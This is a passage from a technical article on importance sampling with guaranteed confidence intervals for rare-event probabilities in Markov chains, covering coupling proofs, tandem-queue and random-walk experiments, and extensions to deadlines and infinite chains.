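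$$h(k)=\frac{(7/3)^k-1}{(7/3)^{10}-1},\qquad h(1)\approx0.000279.$$

To check the condition at position $k$, let $u$ be the true up-probability there. Since $u\le0.3$ and $h(k+1)$ is larger than $h(k-1)$,

$$u\,h(k+1)+(1-u)\,h(k-1)$$
$$\le\ 0.3\,h(k+1)+0.7\,h(k-1)=h(k).$$

At position 1, the proposal goes up with probability 1, because the only other move leads to the safe state. At position 2, where the true up-probability is 0.25, the formula gives 0.658 for going up and 0.225 for going down. The remaining 0.117 is the probability of jumping straight to the safe state, which the original walk can't do.

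Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs fail. The estimate is $0.4\times0.000279$, or about 0.000112. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of failing under $Q$ is 0.369 to 0.431, and multiplying by $h(1)$ gives an interval for $p$ of about 0.000103 to 0.000120. This chain is small enough to solve directly, which gives a true $p$ of 0.000107. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 5.8 million runs for the same accuracy, and 1,000 crude runs would contain no failures 90% of the time.

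A walk with eleven positions doesn't need simulation, but the same proof covers a much larger chain. Suppose the up-probability also depends on the condition of a hundred components, which change at random as the walk proceeds. A state now consists of the position and the condition of every component, so there are far too many states to store. Let $f$ map each state to its position. If the up-probability is at most 0.3 in every state, the calculation above is unchanged, and the simulator still needs only eleven values of $h$.

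### Proving the condition by coupling

The proof for the walk relied on $h$ increasing with position, which follows directly from the formula for $h$. Most reduced chains have no such formula. A computer could find all the values of $\nu$ and then test the inequality, but Barbot points out that this test would have to go through every state of the original chain, which the user can't do. A user also tends to want one proof for all sizes of a model instead of a separate check for each.

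Barbot and colleagues therefore derive the condition from the structure of the two chains. In most models, randomness comes as a short list of events, such as the arrival of a customer. Suppose that each event $e$ has the same probability $p_e$ in state $s$ of the original chain as in state $f(s)$ of the reduced chain. Let $s_e$ be the state to which $e$ takes the original chain from $s$, and let $x_e$ be the state to which it takes the reduced chain from $f(s)$. If

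$$\nu(f(s_e))\ \le\ \nu(x_e)\qquad\text{for every event } e,$$

then

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,h(s')=\sum_e p_e\,\nu(f(s_e))$$
$$\le\ \sum_e p_e\,\nu(x_e)=\nu(f(s))=h(s).$$

The second-last equality is the linear equation that $\nu$ satisfies in the reduced chain. In words, whatever event comes next, the reduced chain must land in a state at least as likely to lead to failure as the image of the original chain's next state. Often these two states of the reduced chain are the same, and there is nothing to prove. Where they differ, the user has to prove the inequality between their failure probabilities without computing either one.

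Coupling does this by running two copies of the reduced chain together, one from $x$ and one from $y$. Each copy, watched on its own, must move with its correct probabilities, but the two may share their random events. Suppose the user can arrange this so that the copy from $x$ fails in every joint run in which the copy from $y$ fails. Then

$$\mathbf 1[\text{copy from } x \text{ fails}]\ \ge\ \mathbf 1[\text{copy from } y \text{ fails}]$$

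in every run, and taking expected values gives $\nu(x)\ge\nu(y)$.

The usual way to arrange it is to give both copies the same events. The user proposes a relation that defines which pairs $(x,y)$ count as "$x$ is at least as bad as $y$", and then needs to check only two conditions. First, whenever a pair satisfies the relation and some event happens to both copies, the new pair must satisfy it too. Second, in every pair that satisfies the relation, $x$ must have failed if $y$ has. By induction, the relation holds for the whole run, so the comparison holds for every pair in the relation.

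For two copies of the constant-0.3 walk, the relation is "$x$ is at or above $y$". Both copies move up or down together until one reaches an end, so the copy that starts higher stays at or above the other.

Splitting the events gives them equal probabilities in the original walk and the reduced walk, even though the two walks have different up-probabilities. With probability $u$ both walks go up, with probability $0.3-u$ the reduced walk goes up while the original goes down, and with probability 0.7 both go down. The walks land in different places only in the second event, where the reduced walk is higher. Barbot generalized this into a rule that a transition may have a higher probability in the reduced chain than in the original if it leads to a state at least as dangerous as the current one, and a lower probability if it leads to a state no more dangerous.

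The method did not originally use coupling. In *Echantillonnage préférentiel pour le model checking statistique*, Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2011) had the user first change the chain's transitions without merging any states, and then merge only states that behaved identically. The 2012 conditions allow both changes at once.

### The tandem-queue proof

Barbot and colleagues work through the method on their running example, the two queues in series. A state $(n_1,n_2)$ gives the number of customers in each queue. At every step one of three events happens:

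- With probability $\lambda$, a customer joins the first queue.
- With probability $\rho_1$, the first queue finishes serving a customer, who moves to the second.
- With probability $\rho_2$, the second queue finishes serving a customer, who leaves.

The three probabilities add up to 1, and a service event at an empty queue changes nothing. The system starts with one customer in the first queue. It fails if the total number of customers reaches $K$ and ends safely if both queues are empty.

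In the reduced chain, the second queue can hold at most $R$ customers. While it is full, the customers in the first queue have to wait there. The function $f$ moves any surplus in the second queue back to the first:

$$f(n_1,n_2)=\begin{cases}(n_1,n_2)&\text{if } n_2\le R,\\(n_1+n_2-R,\;R)&\text{if } n_2>R.\end{cases}$$

The total stays the same, so $f$ maps only the failure state to the reduced failure state and only the empty system to the reduced safe state. With $K=1{,}000$ and $R=10$, the reduced chain has about 11,000 states besides failure, while the original has about 500,000. Blocking customers should make an overflow more likely, because a customer held back in the first queue still needs two services. The proof has to confirm this for every state and event.

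To find where the two chains differ, the user compares them one event at a time, starting from $s=(n_1,n_2)$ in the original chain and $f(s)$ in the reduced chain.

If $n_2<R$, then $f$ changes nothing, and every event has the same effect in both chains.

If $n_2\ge R$, an arrival adds one customer to the first queue in both chains, so $f$ still maps the original chain's state to the reduced chain's state. When the first queue finishes a service, the original chain moves a customer to the second queue and $f$ moves that customer back, so the image is still $f(s)$, and the reduced chain also stays at $f(s)$ because it is blocked. When the second queue finishes a service and $n_2=R$, both chains go to $(n_1,R-1)$.

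That leaves a service at the second queue when $n_2>R$. The original chain goes to $(n_1,n_2-1)$, which still has at least $R$ customers in the second queue, so its image is

$$(n_1+n_2-R-1,\;R).$$

The reduced chain starts from $(n_1+n_2-R,\,R)$ and goes to

$$(n_1+n_2-R,\;R-1).$$

Both states contain $n_1+n_2-1$ customers, but the reduced chain has one more customer in the first queue. The user must show that the reduced chain's state is at least as dangerous as the other.

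**The relation.** Take two copies of the reduced chain, in states $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$. Barbot and colleagues count the first copy as at least as bad as the second if

$$a_1+a_2\ \ge\ b_1+b_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_1\ \ge\ b_1.$$

The first copy has at least as many customers as the second, both in total and in the first queue. The two states the chains reached above satisfy both inequalities. It remains to show that every event preserves them.

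*Arrival.* Both copies gain a customer in the first queue, so both inequalities still hold.

*Service at the first queue.* A customer moves to the second queue or stays put, so neither total changes and the first inequality still holds. If $a_1>b_1$, the first copy loses at most one customer from its first queue, so the second inequality still holds. If $a_1=b_1$, the first inequality implies $a_2\ge b_2$. The first copy moves a customer only if $a_1>0$ and $a_2<R$. Then $b_1>0$ and $b_2<R$, so the second copy also moves one, and the first queues stay equal.

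*Service at the second queue.* The first queues don't change, so the second inequality still holds. If the first copy has more customers in total, it loses at most one, so the first inequality still holds. If the totals are equal, then $a_1\ge b_1$ implies $a_2\le b_2$. If the first copy then loses a customer, $a_2>0$, so $b_2>0$ and the second copy also loses one, which keeps the totals equal.

The inequality between the first queues and the inequality between the totals are both needed, because each helps preserve the other when the other holds with equality. If the relation compared only the totals, it could fail when they are equal, because a service at the second queue could remove a customer from the first copy while the second copy's second queue is empty.

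The comparison still holds when either copy reaches an end state. If the second copy reaches $K$ customers, then by the first inequality the first copy has failed too. If the second copy is empty, it stays at $(0,0)$, and every state satisfies both inequalities with $(0,0)$. If the first copy is empty, so is the second. Once the first copy has failed, the comparison holds whatever the second does. So $\nu(a_1,a_2)\ge\nu(b_1,b_2)$ for every pair in the relation, and the one-step condition holds for every $K$, every $R\ge 1$ and every choice of the three probabilities.

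As a small invented example, let $K=3$, $R=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\rho_1=\rho_2=0.45$. The state $(0,2)$ has too many customers in the second queue, so $f$ maps it to $(1,1)$.

| State | True failure probability $\mu$ | Value of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the start | 0.106 | 0.115 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0.383 | 0.408 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| $(0,2)$ | 0.218 | 0.276 |

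The expected value of $h$ after one step equals its current value in every state except $(0,2)$, where it falls from 0.276 to 0.247. The proposal therefore adds a move to the safe state only at $(0,2)$, with probability 0.106. About 92% of runs fail, and each failing run has weight 0.115.

### Choosing a reduced chain

Barbot and colleagues use a different reduced chain for the tandem queues when they consider the probability that the second queue reaches a given length before it empties, with no limit on the first queue. The original chain then has infinitely many states, so the reduced chain counts customers in the first queue only up to $R$. Once the count reaches $R$, the first queue behaves as if it had an endless supply of customers. Each service there sends a customer to the second queue, and the count stays at $R$.

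The two chains move to different states only when the first queue holds exactly $R$ customers and finishes serving one. The original chain then has $R-1$ customers in that queue, while the reduced chain still has $R$. This proof uses a simpler relation, that the worse copy has at least as many customers in each queue as the other copy. Checking the three events again shows that they preserve this relation, and a finite table of $h$ values gives a guaranteed interval for an infinite chain.

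The method requires the original chain to reach one of its end states with probability 1. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) also simulates a biased chain built from an abstraction of an infinite chain, but it places the corresponding requirement only on the biased chain.

A reduced chain can satisfy the condition but still be useless. Barbot gives an example in which the chain moves from its start to a dangerous state $s_1$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise to a harmless state $s_2$. From $s_1$ it fails with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and from $s_2$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so the true failure probability is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

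Suppose the user merges $s_1$ and $s_2$ into one reduced state that fails with probability $q$. Setting $q=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ would give the right answer at the start, but the one-step condition must also hold at $s_1$, which requires $q$ to be at least $1-\varepsilon$. Then $h(s_0)$ is nearly 1, and a run under the proposal fails with probability only about $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the method is about as inefficient as crude Monte Carlo. Barbot advises against merging states whose failure probabilities are very different, although such states can be hard to identify in a large model.

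### When the condition fails

Suppose the invented walk goes up with probability 0.4 at position 5 and 0.3 everywhere else, but the user keeps the constant-0.3 walk as the reduced chain. At position 5, the expected value of $h$ after one step is then 1.193 times its current value, so the proposal formula gives probabilities that add up to 1.193.

Barbot and colleagues extend the method to such chains by dividing the probabilities by their sum $c(s)$ wherever it exceeds 1. States where the sum is at most 1 still send the remainder to the safe end state. The ratios telescope as before, but each visit to an offending state leaves an extra factor in the weight:

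$$L(\omega)=h(s_0)\prod_{i<n:\;c(\omega_i)>1}c(\omega_i)\ \ge\ h(s_0).$$

A failing run that visits position 5 $v$ times has weight $1.193^v\,h(1)$. With twenty visits the weight is about 34 times $h(1)$, and the weights are unbounded because the number of visits has no limit. The value $h(1) = 0.00028$ is also no longer an upper bound on $p$, which is now 0.00043. If the up-probability at position 5 were 0.6, the variance of the weights would be infinite. Barbot and colleagues offer no guarantee for the extended method.

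The lower end of the interval survives. Every failing run weighs at least $h(s_0)$, so

$$p=E_Q[L\,\mathbf 1_F]\ \ge\ h(s_0)\,Q(F).$$

Multiplying the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for $Q(F)$ by $h(s_0)$ therefore still gives a guaranteed lower bound on $p$.

A simulator can compute $c(s)$ at each state it visits and report an error if the sum exceeds 1. This catches some mistakes but can't replace the proof, because the proposal tends not to visit states where $h$ is much too small. A batch that misses those states has equal weights throughout and looks like a valid application of the method.

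The user can restore the guarantee with a more pessimistic reduced chain. A walk that goes up with probability 0.4 everywhere satisfies the condition again, but its $h(1)$ is 0.0088, about 20 times the true $p$. About 49 of 1,000 runs would fail instead of all of them, and the interval would be correspondingly wider.

### What the user must supply

The simulator needs explicit transition probabilities. At each state it visits, it multiplies the probability of every possible next state by a ratio of $h$ values, then adds up the results to find the probability of the extra move. For the tandem queues, this means three events per step. A program that only returns a random next state doesn't provide these probabilities, and neither does a recording of past runs. The simulator needs them only at the states it visits, but the proof must cover every state it could visit.

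The reduced chain must be small enough to solve, and the solution must be accurate. Barbot and colleagues compute it with a numerical model checker, whose answers contain small errors. In many states the one-step condition holds with equality, so an error in the wrong direction slightly violates it. If each value of $\nu$ has a relative error of up to one in a million, the excess factors could add up to about 0.2% of the weight over 1,000 steps. This is small compared with the width of most intervals, but a strict guarantee has to allow for it. The values don't have to be the exact failure probabilities of any chain, because the telescoping argument uses only the one-step inequality, the value 1 at the failure state and the value 0 at the safe state. A user may therefore use larger values of $h$ as long as these conditions hold.

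The states of the reduced chain also need an ordering by danger that every event preserves. Queues tend to have one, since an extra customer rarely makes a state less dangerous. The method doesn't cover a system in which the same event makes a bad state better and a good state worse, unless the user finds a subtler relation. Even for the tandem queues, the obvious ordering by total number of customers was not enough.

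Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny say in *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains* that designing the reduced chain requires some understanding of how the system works. Barbot later described a class of systems, made of many similar interacting processes, for which software can construct a suitable reduced chain automatically.

The proof itself is still needed, and Barbot and colleagues wrote it by hand for each example. They expected that theorem provers could do this instead, since the work consists of checking inequalities that contain parameters, as in the tandem-queue proof. Research on program verification supports this. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) uses a formal logic for pairs of programs to prove an ordering of the same general kind, in which a program that flips a coin more times tends to count more heads. However, the proof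 has to work around the logic's rule for loops because the two programs stop at different times.

In *Constraint-Based Synthesis of Coupling Proofs*, Albarghouthi and Hsu (2018) automated the search for a coupling. They reduced it to the purely logical problem of finding a function that matches the random choices of one run with those of the other so that a given formula holds for all inputs. Their prototype proved properties such as the uniformity and independence of a program's outputs. Comparing the failure probabilities of two states of a reduced chain is a different task, but it has the same form because the unknown is again the relation between the two copies.

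## Results of the coupling method and its extensions

The interval from the coupling method is wide or narrow depending on how far the known bound $h(s_0)$ lies above the failure probability $p$. How small $p$ is hardly matters. Write $r=h(s_0)/p$. A run under the proposal fails with probability $1/r$, and a Clopper–Pearson interval for that probability has a width of about $2z\sqrt{(1/r)(1-1/r)/N}$. Multiplying by $h(s_0)$ and dividing by $p$ gives the relative width of the interval for $p$:

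$$\frac{\text{width}}{p}\ \approx\ 2z\sqrt{\frac{r-1}{N}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 at 95% confidence and 2.576 at 99%. With $r=2$ and 10,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 4% as wide as $p$, whether $p$ is one in a thousand or $10^{-100}$. With $r=100$ it is 39% as wide. With $r=10{,}000$ the batch contains about one failure, which is too few for a useful interval. If $r$ is exactly 1, every run fails and the approximation gives zero, but the Clopper–Pearson interval still has a relative width of about $3.7/N$.

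The formula also helps check published results, because the tables often list the bound, estimate, number of runs and width side by side.

### Tandem queues

The experiments use COSMOS, a statistical model checker for a class of random systems that includes Markov chains (Ballarini and Barbot, 2021, *Cosmos*). Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny modified it for their 2012 paper and solved the reduced chains with PRISM, another model checker. Importance sampling makes each step slower, and Barbot measured a slowdown of about 5.5 times on the tandem queues.

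In the first experiment, the two queues overflow when they together hold 50 customers. Arrivals have probability 0.1 and each service 0.45, and the reduced chain allows at most four customers in the second queue. From 20,000 runs, Barbot and colleagues estimated $p$ as $3.8017\times10^{-31}$, with an interval $9.63\times10^{-33}$ wide. The estimate is within about 0.013% of the numerical solution, $3.8012\times10^{-31}$, but such close agreement is partly luck. If the interval has 99% confidence, the level that fits the widths elsewhere in the paper, the standard error is about 0.5%, and an estimate would come this close only about one time in 50. Barbot later repeated the experiment for a thesis and obtained $3.79\times10^{-31}$.

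With the same settings and number of runs, an earlier method by Dupuis, Sezer and Wang gave an estimate of $3.75\times10^{-31}$ and an interval of width $6.4\times10^{-32}$, more than six times the width of the guaranteed interval. Their proposal is provably efficient in the limit as overflows become rarer, but their interval relies on the normal approximation. The guaranteed interval is narrower because $h(s_0)$ is only about 1.5 times $p$.

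Barbot extended the comparison to four and nine queues and found intervals 5 to 70 times narrower than those of Dupuis and colleagues. The comparison also includes the best proposal that ignores the current state, an older one that swaps the arrival rate with the smallest service rate. With nine queues and a limit of 20 customers, this proposal gave an estimate of $7.7\times10^{-20}$ for a probability of $3.2\times10^{-14}$, about 400,000 times too low.

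Barbot and colleagues then made the queues busier, with an arrival probability of 0.32 and service probabilities of 0.34, and raised the limit $K$ on the number of customers.

| $K$ | States | Numerical solution | COSMOS estimate | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,201 | 0.01177 | 0.01156 | 0.00086 |
| 500 | 251,001 | $2.06\times10^{-12}$ | $2.075\times10^{-12}$ | $1.72\times10^{-13}$ |
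| 1,000 | 1 million | $2.87\times10^{-25}$ | $2.906\times10^{-25}$ | $2.52\times10^{-26}$ |
| 5,000 | 25 million | none after 12 hours | $7.10\times10^{-130}$ | $1.21\times10^{-130}$ |

For the largest system, solving the reduced chain took 51 minutes and the simulation 18 minutes. Barbot and colleagues calculated that crude Monte Carlo would have taken $10^{120}$ times as long.

No exact value is available for $K=5{,}000$, but extrapolating from smaller cases gives a rough check. The numerical solutions for $K=500$ and $K=1{,}000$ are both within 2% of $0.061\,K\,(0.32/0.34)^K$. For $K=5{,}000$ this expression gives about $6.9\times10^{-130}$, which is inside the reported interval.

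That interval is twice as wide, relative to the estimate, as the one for $K=1{,}000$. If both used the same number of runs, $r-1$ was about four times as large. The likely cause is the choice of $R$, the maximum number of customers the reduced chain allows in the second queue. Barbot and colleagues aimed for a ratio $r$ below 1.5. (The paper prints the ratio inverted, as $p/h(s_0)<1.5$, which is always true.) To choose $R$, they fitted the rule $R\approx36.3\ln K-126$ to smaller cases. The rule gives 183 for $K=5{,}000$, but they used 150.

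The thesis keeps the limit at 50 customers and adds more queues, with 100,000 runs for each system. The numerical solver needed 21 hours for eight queues and ran out of memory at nine. COSMOS took 28 minutes for eight queues and a little over three days for eleven, the largest system, which has 418 billion states. For eleven queues, $r$ was 1.09 and the width of the interval was 0.5% of the estimate. At 99% confidence, the formula above reproduces the interval widths to the precision printed for all ten systems with two or more queues.

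Barbot ran the same systems with the variant that rescales the probabilities in each state instead of sending the remainder to the safe state. For ten queues, the interval widths in units of $10^{-42}$ were 0.045 for the original method, 0.094 for the variant with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.007 for the variant with the normal approximation. (The printed Hoeffding widths match an error probability of 2% instead of 1%.) The small width under the normal approximation implies that the weights vary very little under the variant, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account. Gaffke's interval does, and with so many runs it should be about six times narrower than the interval from the original method.

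### Parallel random walks

The second model in the 2012 paper has several walkers on a line of 15 positions, all starting in the middle. Each walker represents a process that finishes its job at position 1 and aborts at position 15. A step towards 15 has weight 0.3 and a step towards 1 has weight 0.7. Walker $i$ can only move towards 1 when it is in the same position as walker $i+1$. The system fails if a majority of the walkers reach position 15.

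With 11 walkers there are $15^{11}$ states, more than 8 trillion. The reduced chain drops the rule about shared positions. The walkers are then independent and interchangeable, so we only need to count how many stand at each position, which leaves about 4.5 million states. Barbot and colleagues report proving the condition for this model. Intuitively, dropping the rule makes failure more likely because the rule only held walkers back from position 15.

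| Walkers | States | Numerical solution | COSMOS estimate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750,000 | $1.88\times10^{-9}$ | $1.94\times10^{-9}$ | 18,000 |
| 7 | 170 million | $2.93\times10^{-12}$ | $2.92\times10^{-12}$ | 50,000 |
| 8 | 2 billion | out of memory | $1.86\times10^{-15}$ | 145,000 |
| 10 | 570 billion | out of memory | $3.12\times10^{-18}$ | 371,000 |
| 11 | 8 trillion | out of memory | $7.90\times10^{-18}$ | 321,000 |

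The probability goes up from ten walkers to eleven because six form a majority in both cases.

Barbot and colleagues stopped each simulation when the interval was a tenth as wide as the estimate, so a better reduced chain needed fewer runs. At 99% confidence, the run counts imply an $r$ of about 7 for five walkers and about 140 for ten. With more walkers, the dropped rule would have applied more often, and $h(s_0)$ rises further above $p$. Fewer than 1% of the runs with ten walkers failed. The 11-walker simulation took almost 19 hours.

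Stopping once the interval reaches a chosen width weakens the guarantee, even for a Clopper–Pearson interval. With thousands of failures in each batch, the loss is probably small. Sampling until a preset number of failures would have avoided the problem, since an exact interval exists for that case too.

The paper also lists a result for a single walker, but its interval cannot be exact. A single walker shares its position with no other walker, so the reduced chain is the same as the original and $h(s_0)=p=0.00113$. COSMOS stopped after one run and returned the correct value with an interval of width zero. However, after one failure in one run, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval extends from $0.005\,h(s_0)$ to $h(s_0)$. The normal approximation gives a width of zero when all the observed values are equal.

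The 2012 paper doesn't name the interval it used. According to Barbot, COSMOS offers Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding intervals, the normal approximation and the Chow–Robbins method, which samples until the interval reaches a chosen width and has only approximate coverage. Only Chow–Robbins is designed for such a stopping rule, so COSMOS probably used it or something similar for the walkers. The thesis says its own intervals for the original method came from binomial bounds. In its results for a single queue, where again every run fails, the interval has a small positive width, as it should.

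### An infinite queue and a bound that was too loose

The third experiment uses the tandem queues with no limit on the first queue. Failure means that the second queue reaches a given length before it empties. Here $R$ is the number at which the reduced chain stops counting customers in the first queue.

| Target length | $R$ | $h(s_0)$ | Estimate of $p$ | $r$ | Width divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
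| 25 | 12 | $1.16\times10^{-5}$ | $1.48\times10^{-6}$ | 7.8 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 29 | $2.98\times10^{-10}$ | $3.81\times10^{-11}$ | 7.8 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 66 | $1.87\times10^{-19}$ | $4.22\times10^{-20}$ | 4.4 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 370 | $1.03\times10^{-90}$ | $6.63\times10^{-91}$ | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 740 | $3.24\times10^{-177}$ | $3.95\times10^{-179}$ | 82 | 1.01 |

For the target of 500, the paper gives a width of $8.05\times10^{-32}$, which would be about $10^{59}$ times the estimate. Barbot's thesis gives $8.05\times10^{-92}$, so the exponent in the paper is a misprint. The corrected width is still somewhat larger than the $5.7\times10^{-92}$ that the formula predicts for the 2,000 runs reported in both works. The formula predicts $8.0\times10^{-92}$ for 1,000 runs, so the number of runs may also be wrong.

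At a target length of 1,000, the reduced chain was too pessimistic. From experiments with short queues, Barbot and colleagues had concluded that an $R$ of at least 0.74 times the target length keeps $r$ below 10, but here that choice of $R$ gave an $r$ of 82. Only about 37 of the 3,000 runs can have failed, and the interval is as wide as the estimate. It still fixes a probability near $10^{-178}$ to within a small factor, and more runs would narrow it. The simulation took only three minutes, while solving the reduced chain took almost seven hours.

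The fourth experiment, on whether the second queue reaches its limit before the first does, was a failure. In the reduced chain, the second queue always holds at least $R$ customers, which keeps it closer to its limit. Barbot and colleagues proved the one-step condition by coupling, so the interval was valid. But $h(s_0)$ was far above $p$ even when $R$ was small compared with the limit. A small $R$ removes few states from the chain, and a larger $R$ would remove more but raise $h(s_0)$ further.

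The paper gives no figures for this case, but if $h(s_0)$ is a million times $p$, a batch of 10,000 runs will most likely contain no failures. The one-sided 95% upper bound is then $3h(s_0)/10{,}000$, or 300 times $p$. Barbot and colleagues left open the search for a better reduced chain.

### Failures before a deadline

A failure that is certain to happen eventually may still be rare within the next hour. The reduced chain from the earlier experiments is useless for estimating the probability of failure within a deadline, since its failure probability without a deadline may be 1 in every state. Barbot and colleagues adapted the method to deadlines in their paper on continuous-time Markov chains. Such a chain stays in each state for an exponentially distributed time before it moves, and the average time can differ from state to state.

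They use a standard technique called uniformization. The user picks a rate $\Lambda$ at least as high as the rate of leaving any state, and adds moves from a state to itself wherever the true rate is lower. Moves then occur at the same rate everywhere, so the number of moves before a deadline $\tau$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\Lambda\tau$. If $p_n$ is the probability of failing within $n$ moves, the probability of failing before the deadline is

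$$p_\tau=\sum_{n\ge0}e^{-\Lambda\tau}\,\frac{(\Lambda\tau)^n}{n!}\;p_n.$$

To estimate $p_n$, the simulator treats the number of remaining moves $v$ as part of the state. Let $\nu_v(x)$ be the probability that the reduced chain fails within $v$ moves from $x$. The one-step condition becomes

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,\nu_{v-1}(f(s'))\ \le\ \nu_v(f(s)),$$

and when it holds, every failing run of at most $n$ moves has weight $\nu_n(f(s_0))$. In the thesis, Barbot proves that a coupling made for the version without a deadline also works here. If the more dangerous copy has failed whenever the other has, it fails at least as early, so the comparison holds for any number of moves. The rule that lets some transitions have different probabilities in the two chains doesn't carry over, because its proof adds moves from a state to itself, and these use up time.

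Each $p_n$ gets its own interval. The user multiplies the ends by the Poisson probabilities and adds them up, and the probability that any interval misses is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. In the experiment, Barbot and colleagues estimated the probability that a series of queues holds more than 50 customers within 100 time units and before it empties. They computed intervals for values of $n$ from 50 to 206, each from 1,000 runs and with an error probability of one in a million. Fewer than 50 moves can't produce an overflow. For more than 206 moves, they used the probability of overflow without a deadline, which is never smaller than $p_n$, and gave its interval an error probability of 0.001. The total is

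$$156\times10^{-6}+0.001=0.001156.$$

With five queues, the estimate and the numerical solution were both $3.941\times10^{-11}$. COSMOS was about ten times faster than PRISM and used up to 28 times less memory, although PRISM was faster for up to four queues. With six or more queues, PRISM ran out of memory. The largest system, with eight queues and about 45 trillion states, took three days and gave an estimate of $1.05\times10^{-9}$, with an interval whose width was 2.6% of the estimate.

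Memory can be a problem for COSMOS too, because the simulator needs a separate table of $\nu_v$ for every $v$. The computer calculates each table from the one for $v-1$, starting at zero, but a simulated run uses them in reverse order, starting at $n$. For 206 moves, instead of storing all 206 tables, the simulator can keep roughly every fourteenth and recompute the ones in between, which takes about 28 tables at a time, or use a scheme based on powers of two that needs about eight. For eight queues, the full set didn't fit in memory. The powers-of-two scheme used 5.2 gigabytes instead of 7.5 and lengthened the simulation by 2%.

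### Results without a proof of the condition

Barbot also applied the method to models for which the one-step condition had not been proved, and the results show how much the method depends on that condition. One of these models is the dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. The system fails if all of them hold their right fork at once, so that nobody can eat, before they have finished a set number of meals.

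| Philosophers | $h(s_0)$ | Numerical solution | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $9.95\times10^{-7}$ | $1.59\times10^{-6}$ | $1.60\times10^{-6}$ |
| 10 | $1.85\times10^{-12}$ | $2.36\times10^{-11}$ | $6.01\times10^{-12}$ |
| 15 | $3.98\times10^{-17}$ | $3.40\times10^{-16}$ | $5.87\times10^{-19}$ |

In all three systems $h(s_0)$ is below the true probability, which is impossible when the condition holds. The estimate is good for five philosophers, but too low by a factor of about four for ten and almost 600 for fifteen. Rare runs have far larger weights than the others. In the simulation of ten philosophers, one run with a weight of about $10^{-6}$ contributed more to the estimate than 5,000 runs with weights near $2\times10^{-12}$ combined.

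The other model is a signalling cascade in a living cell, in which each layer of proteins activates the next. Barbot estimated the probability that every protein in the last layer is fully activated within 10 time units. The reduced model keeps the same reactions but has fewer molecules in the upper layers. At two sizes for which a numerical solver could provide the answer, a million runs gave these nominal 99% intervals:

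| Size | Numerical solution | Normal approximation | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.18\times10^{-26}$ | $3.75\times10^{-27}$ to $5.88\times10^{-26}$ | $3.75\times10^{-27}$ to $4.54\times10^{-25}$ |
| 3 | $2.56\times10^{-39}$ | $4.34\times10^{-42}$ to $1.72\times10^{-39}$ | $4.34\times10^{-42}$ to $1.82\times10^{-38}$ |

The normal approximation misses the true value both times. (According to the thesis text, the Hoeffding interval for size 3 misses too, but the printed interval contains the value.) Hoeffding's inequality needs a proven limit on the weights, and no such limit is available without the one-step condition. For a second property of the cascade, one of the five Hoeffding intervals that Barbot could check ended at 0.00121, below the true value of 0.00127.

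Cosmos' *Rare Events* page lists a biological case study among the method's successful applications. The thesis handled cascades too large for the numerical solver, but its confidence intervals for them are not guaranteed.

### Infinite chains in which runs may never end

The 2012 method assumes that every run of the original chain ends, which can be false in an infinite chain. Suppose a walk on the whole numbers goes up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, and reaching 0 counts as failure. From position $m$, the walk fails with probability $(3/7)^m$, and otherwise it drifts upwards forever. The simulator can never stop such a run and record it as safe, because a return to 0 always remains possible.

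A chain is decisive if, with probability 1, a run reaches either a failure state or a state from which failure is impossible. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad prove in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* that ordinary statistical model checking finishes with probability 1 exactly when the chain is decisive. They then use importance sampling to replace a chain that isn't decisive with one that is.

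In the example, a walk that goes up with probability 0.6 can serve as the reduced chain. This walk is also infinite, but $h$ has the formula $h(m)=(2/3)^m$, so it doesn't have to be computed numerically. From every position above 1, the usual construction gives a proposal that goes up with probability $0.7\times2/3\approx0.467$, down with probability $0.3\times3/2=0.45$, and to the safe end state with the remaining 0.083. Every run now ends eventually, and every failing run from position $m$ has weight $(2/3)^m$, so counting failures again gives a guaranteed interval.

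Younes, Clarke and Zuliani earlier proposed stopping each run with a small fixed probability at every step and weighting the successful runs to correct for this. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad point out that this is also importance sampling, and that the weights generally have no upper bound, so the method doesn't give a true confidence interval.

Their own method works for what they call layered Markov chains. Each state has a level (a whole number), a step can lower the level by at most one, and each level contains finitely many states. A step may raise the level by any amount. Write $P^+(s)$ and $P^-(s)$ for the probabilities that the next step from $s$ raises or lowers the level. The chain is divergent if there are a number $b>1/2$ and a level $n_0$ such that

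$$\frac{P^+(s)}{P^+(s)+P^-(s)}\ \ge\ b$$

in every state above $n_0$ from which the level can change in one step. In other words, the chain tends to move away from the low levels once it is above $n_0$. A walk that goes up with any probability $a$ strictly between $1/2$ and $b$ then satisfies the one-step condition, and the resulting proposal is decisive.

The chain can behave in any way at level $n_0$ or below. The failure states lie in this region, and $h$ is set to 1 throughout it. Above it,

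$$h(s)=\left(\frac{1-a}{a}\right)^{\text{level}(s)-n_0}.$$

The one-step condition needs a proof only outside the region. It holds automatically inside because $h$ is never above 1. The user may enlarge the region to get a larger $b$, but if the run then starts inside the region, $h(s_0)$ is 1 and every failing run has weight 1. Failures are then no more common than under the original distribution, and the only benefit of importance sampling is that the runs end.

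For a divergent chain, the user needs only the inequality above, not a coupling proof. Decisiveness alone doesn't ensure short runs, but the expected length of a run is finite if $P^+(s)$ also stays above some positive constant at all higher levels.

### Sampling compared with numerical computation

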